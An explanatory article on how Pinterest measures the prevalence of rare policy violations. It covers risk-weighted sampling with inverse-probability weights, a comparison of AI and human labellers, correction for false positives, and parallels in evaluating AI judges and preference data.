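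Xu and O'Sullivan (2026) report in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* that, even at the lower price, labelling separate samples for every version of the site in every Pinterest experiment would be too slow and expensive. They use labelled content to calibrate a cheaper score, then estimate prevalence in each experiment from that score.

### Oversampling risky content and correcting for it

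A random sample of views would consist almost entirely of harmless content. Pinterest already has safety models that give each item a risk score, so it samples items with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant)

An item with twice the views and three times the risk score has about six times the chance of entering the sample. The constant gives every item some chance, however low its score. Items too new to have a score get a typical one, such as the day's median. An AI model then labels each sampled item using the policy text. The risk score affects only which items the model labels.

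The sample contains far too much risky content to represent the site, so Pinterest divides each item's views by its probability of selection:

estimated prevalence = sum of (views / probability) for violating items ÷ sum of (views / probability) for all sampled items

This is inverse-probability weighting. An item with a tenth of the usual chance of selection represents ten times as many others. Since Pinterest's selection probabilities already include views, the views cancel out, and each label's weight is inversely proportional to the item's risk score.

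Suppose a site has only low-risk and high-risk content, and Pinterest's method draws 10,000 items:

| | Low-risk | High-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of views | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Share that violates the policy | 0.1% | 20% | 0.299% |
| Risk score | 0.05 | 0.55 | |
| Labels | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Violations found | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Weight of each label (1 / risk score) | 20 | 1.82 | |
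| Weighted violations | 180 | 364 | 544 |
| Weighted labels | 180,000 | 1,818 | 181,818 |

The raw rate is 209 out of 10,000, or 2.09%, seven times the true prevalence. The weighted rate is 544 / 181,818, or 0.299%, which is correct.

The nine low-risk violations make up a third of the weighted total. Finding one more would raise the estimate by 0.011 percentage points, eleven times as much as finding one more high-risk violation. Pinterest therefore flags days when a few heavily weighted items dominate the result.

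### Finding more violations and measuring more precisely

Pinterest can strengthen the tilt by raising the risk score to a higher power. In the example, this keeps turning up more violations, but beyond a certain point it makes the estimate less precise:

| Power of the risk score | High-risk labels | Violations found | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | 100 | 30 | 0.055 |
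| 1 | 1,000 | 209 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 5,500 | about 1,100 | 0.047 |
| 3 | about 9,300 | about 1,860 | 0.12 |

With a power of 3, only about 700 labels remain for the content that gets 99% of views. The estimate is then worse than one from a sample drawn without regard to risk, even though it is based on 60 times as many violations.

Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 300,000 items and 10,000 labels. Sampling by risk score raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the 95% confidence interval by 46%. Without the score, the same precision would require about 3.4 times as many labels. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by about another 15%. Raising the score to the fourth power made violations a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the original score.

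They also tested the effect of an out-of-date risk model. The interval grew 27% wider with moderately degraded scores and 63% wider with badly degraded ones, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. A poor risk score wastes labels but doesn't bias the result, because the weights depend on the probabilities Pinterest actually used.

In production, Pinterest uses the plain score. Over a year of daily runs, its samples contained six to eleven times as many violations as samples based on views alone would have:

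| Policy area | Increase in violations found | Typical labels per day | Smallest detectable change from week to week |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 times | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 11.4 times | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10.8 times | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The changes in the last column are relative to the area's average, so the smallest detectable rise in area A would be from 1% to 1.06%. Dobi and colleagues don't compare production precision with and without the risk score. In the two-group example, finding seven times as many violations improved precision only as much as collecting about 2.3 times as many labels would have, so the gain in precision is probably smaller than the first column suggests.

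Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, but the figures for area C allow a rough estimate. Detecting a 5% change takes about 900 equally weighted violations a day, or 9% of the 10,000 labels. If the risk score made violations 10.8 times as common in the sample as among all views, they make up roughly 0.8% of views. A violation ten times rarer would need many more labels or a longer measurement period. Meta reports only an upper limit for its rarest violations, according to its *Prevalence metric*.

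More labels don't always help. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and changes in what people post affect the daily figure more than sampling error does.

### AI labels compared with human ones

Pinterest tests its labellers on a gold set, a collection of items that policy experts have labelled. The table compares each labeller with one trained reviewer who isn't an expert, in percentage points:

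| Labeller | Violations caught, area A | Harmless items flagged, area A | Violations caught, area B | Harmless items flagged, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Majority of three AI labels | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |

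Three AI labels combined are almost as accurate as one person, but less accurate than the majority vote of three people that Pinterest used before the switch. In area A, they catch about eight percentage points fewer of the violations than three people do. Pinterest therefore accepted some loss of accuracy on each item so that it could measure daily.

Gemini 3.1 Pro catches the most violations in both areas but also flags the most harmless items. That could suit a moderation team that wants to miss as few violations as possible, but it is usually a bad tradeoff for estimating prevalence.

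### Why a 1% false-positive rate swamps a 0.1% prevalence

Suppose violations receive 1,000 out of every million views, a prevalence of 0.1%. The AI labeller catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless content:

- violations correctly flagged: 900 views
- harmless content wrongly flagged: 9,990 views

The measured prevalence is 1.089%, almost eleven times the true figure, and 92% of the flagged views went to harmless content. If Pinterest halved the true prevalence, the measured figure would fall only to 1.04%, a relative drop of about 4%, which is too small for Pinterest to detect in any of the three policy areas. If the labeller instead caught only half the violations but never flagged harmless content, the estimate would be half the true figure, but it would still fall by half when the true prevalence did.

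Oversampling risky content doesn't solve this. In the two-group example, a 1% false-positive rate adds about 98 wrong labels to the 209 real violations. But 90 of the wrong labels are on low-risk items, each with a weight of 20, so the estimate rises from 0.3% to 1.3%.

Human labellers also flag harmless content by mistake, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Pinterest's experts usually find that the AI's false positives are borderline rather than plainly innocent. An inflated figure may therefore still reflect content users would rather not see, but it doesn't measure violations of the written policy.

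AI developers who count rare conversations have a similar problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that conversations suggesting psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so uncommon that small differences in measurement can substantially change the reported numbers.

### Correcting for the labeller's errors

If Pinterest knows the labeller's error rates, it can work backwards to the true prevalence with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

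true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of violations that the labeller catches and f is the share of harmless content that it flags. In the example, (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) gives 0.1%, the true violation rate.

But the formula works only if f is known very precisely. If people checked 10,000 harmless items and found that the AI had flagged 1% of them, the standard error of that rate would be 0.1 percentage points, as large as the prevalence. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about a million checks. If the false-positive rate were only 0.01%, 10,000 checks would be enough. It is therefore much better to use a labeller that rarely flags harmless content than to correct for one that often does, and Pinterest writes its prompts to limit false positives.

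*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to AI judges and shows how to divide the human checks between truly positive and truly negative items. When positives are rare, nearly all the checks should go to negatives, because an error in f distorts the estimate far more than an error in r.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but applies the correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between AI and human labels gets close to the smallest change it wants to detect. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the first threshold is a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. When violations are this rare, cheap AI labels can still require a lot of human work. To be 95% sure that the false-positive rate is below 0.01%, people would have to check about 30,000 harmless items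 and find that the AI had wrongly flagged none of them.

### Where the human labels go

Pinterest's experts build and update a gold set, and a new AI labeller must pass a test against it before Pinterest publishes the labeller's results. When choosing what the experts label next, Pinterest favours items that a model predicts are less likely to resemble content already in the gold set. The cheaper AI labels go mostly to popular and risky content.

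The gold sets can't measure how often the labeller errs on ordinary traffic. The adult-content set, for example, is split roughly evenly between violations and harmless items, and includes many difficult cases. On that set, Tian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged up to 48 percentage points more of the harmless items than one person did. Its error rate on holiday photos and recipes is presumably far lower.

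Pinterest therefore also has people check a random subsample of each day's AI labels. Because the subsample comes from the daily sample, Pinterest knows each item's chance of being selected and can apply the same weights to estimate error rates for the content users view. These checks can also reveal confident mistakes, which Pinterest would miss if people reviewed only the cases the AI was uncertain about.

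Pinterest runs the AI labeller on both new gold-set items and an old, fixed version of the set to find out why accuracy has changed. A fall on new items alone suggests that content has changed in ways the labeller doesn't handle well, while a fall on the old version, with the same model and prompt, suggests a technical fault. When measured prevalence jumps, Pinterest relabels the day's sample and sends the most influential violations to experts before accepting the rise as real.

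### Preference labels for measurement and for training

Inverse-probability weighting works for preference labels when the aim is measurement. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site collected more votes on pairs of models whose ranking was uncertain. Each vote's weight was divided by the probability of showing that pair, so the extra votes made the ranking more precise without distorting it. The site's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows extra sampling of new and leading models and corrects for it by reweighting.

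The same idea can help a developer estimate how often rare failures occur. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) first make a model's failures more common. They reverse the change that safety training made to the model's word probabilities and continue past the original values. They then use about 1,000 labels to estimate how often the safety-trained model itself fails.

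Labelling errors distort a rare failure rate much more than an overall win rate. If people prefer a new model's answers 55% of the time and an AI judge labels 90% of pairs correctly whichever model wins, the measured win rate will be 54%. A judge with the same accuracy would measure a 0.1% failure rate as about 10%.

The correction is less reliable when the judge's error rates differ between the models being compared. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. With one judge, r − f was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying the same error rates to both models can then reverse their ranking, and in one of Fiedler's tests the corrected figures gave high confidence that the worse model was better. A developer comparing models therefore needs human checks on answers from each of them.

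Training pipelines seldom record the selection probabilities that this kind of measurement needs. Many always label the highest-ranked items, so everything else has zero probability of being selected. Weighting can't correct for kinds of prompts that had no chance of selection. Filtering after labelling adds to the problem, as when Meta discarded near-ties from Llama 3's human comparisons.

In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) suggest a simple remedy, picking items at random some of the time and by the usual selection rule otherwise. Every item then has a known chance of selection, but items that only the random draws can reach get large weights, which may make estimates noisy.

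Even with the right probabilities, a developer may not want to use the weights in training. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or harmful for neural networks. The weights can also defeat the purpose of targeting. In the two-group example, they would give each high-risk label an eleventh of the influence of a low-risk one. A developer who oversampled dangerous requests so that a model would learn more from them can leave the weights out of training and use them only to estimate how often the model fails.
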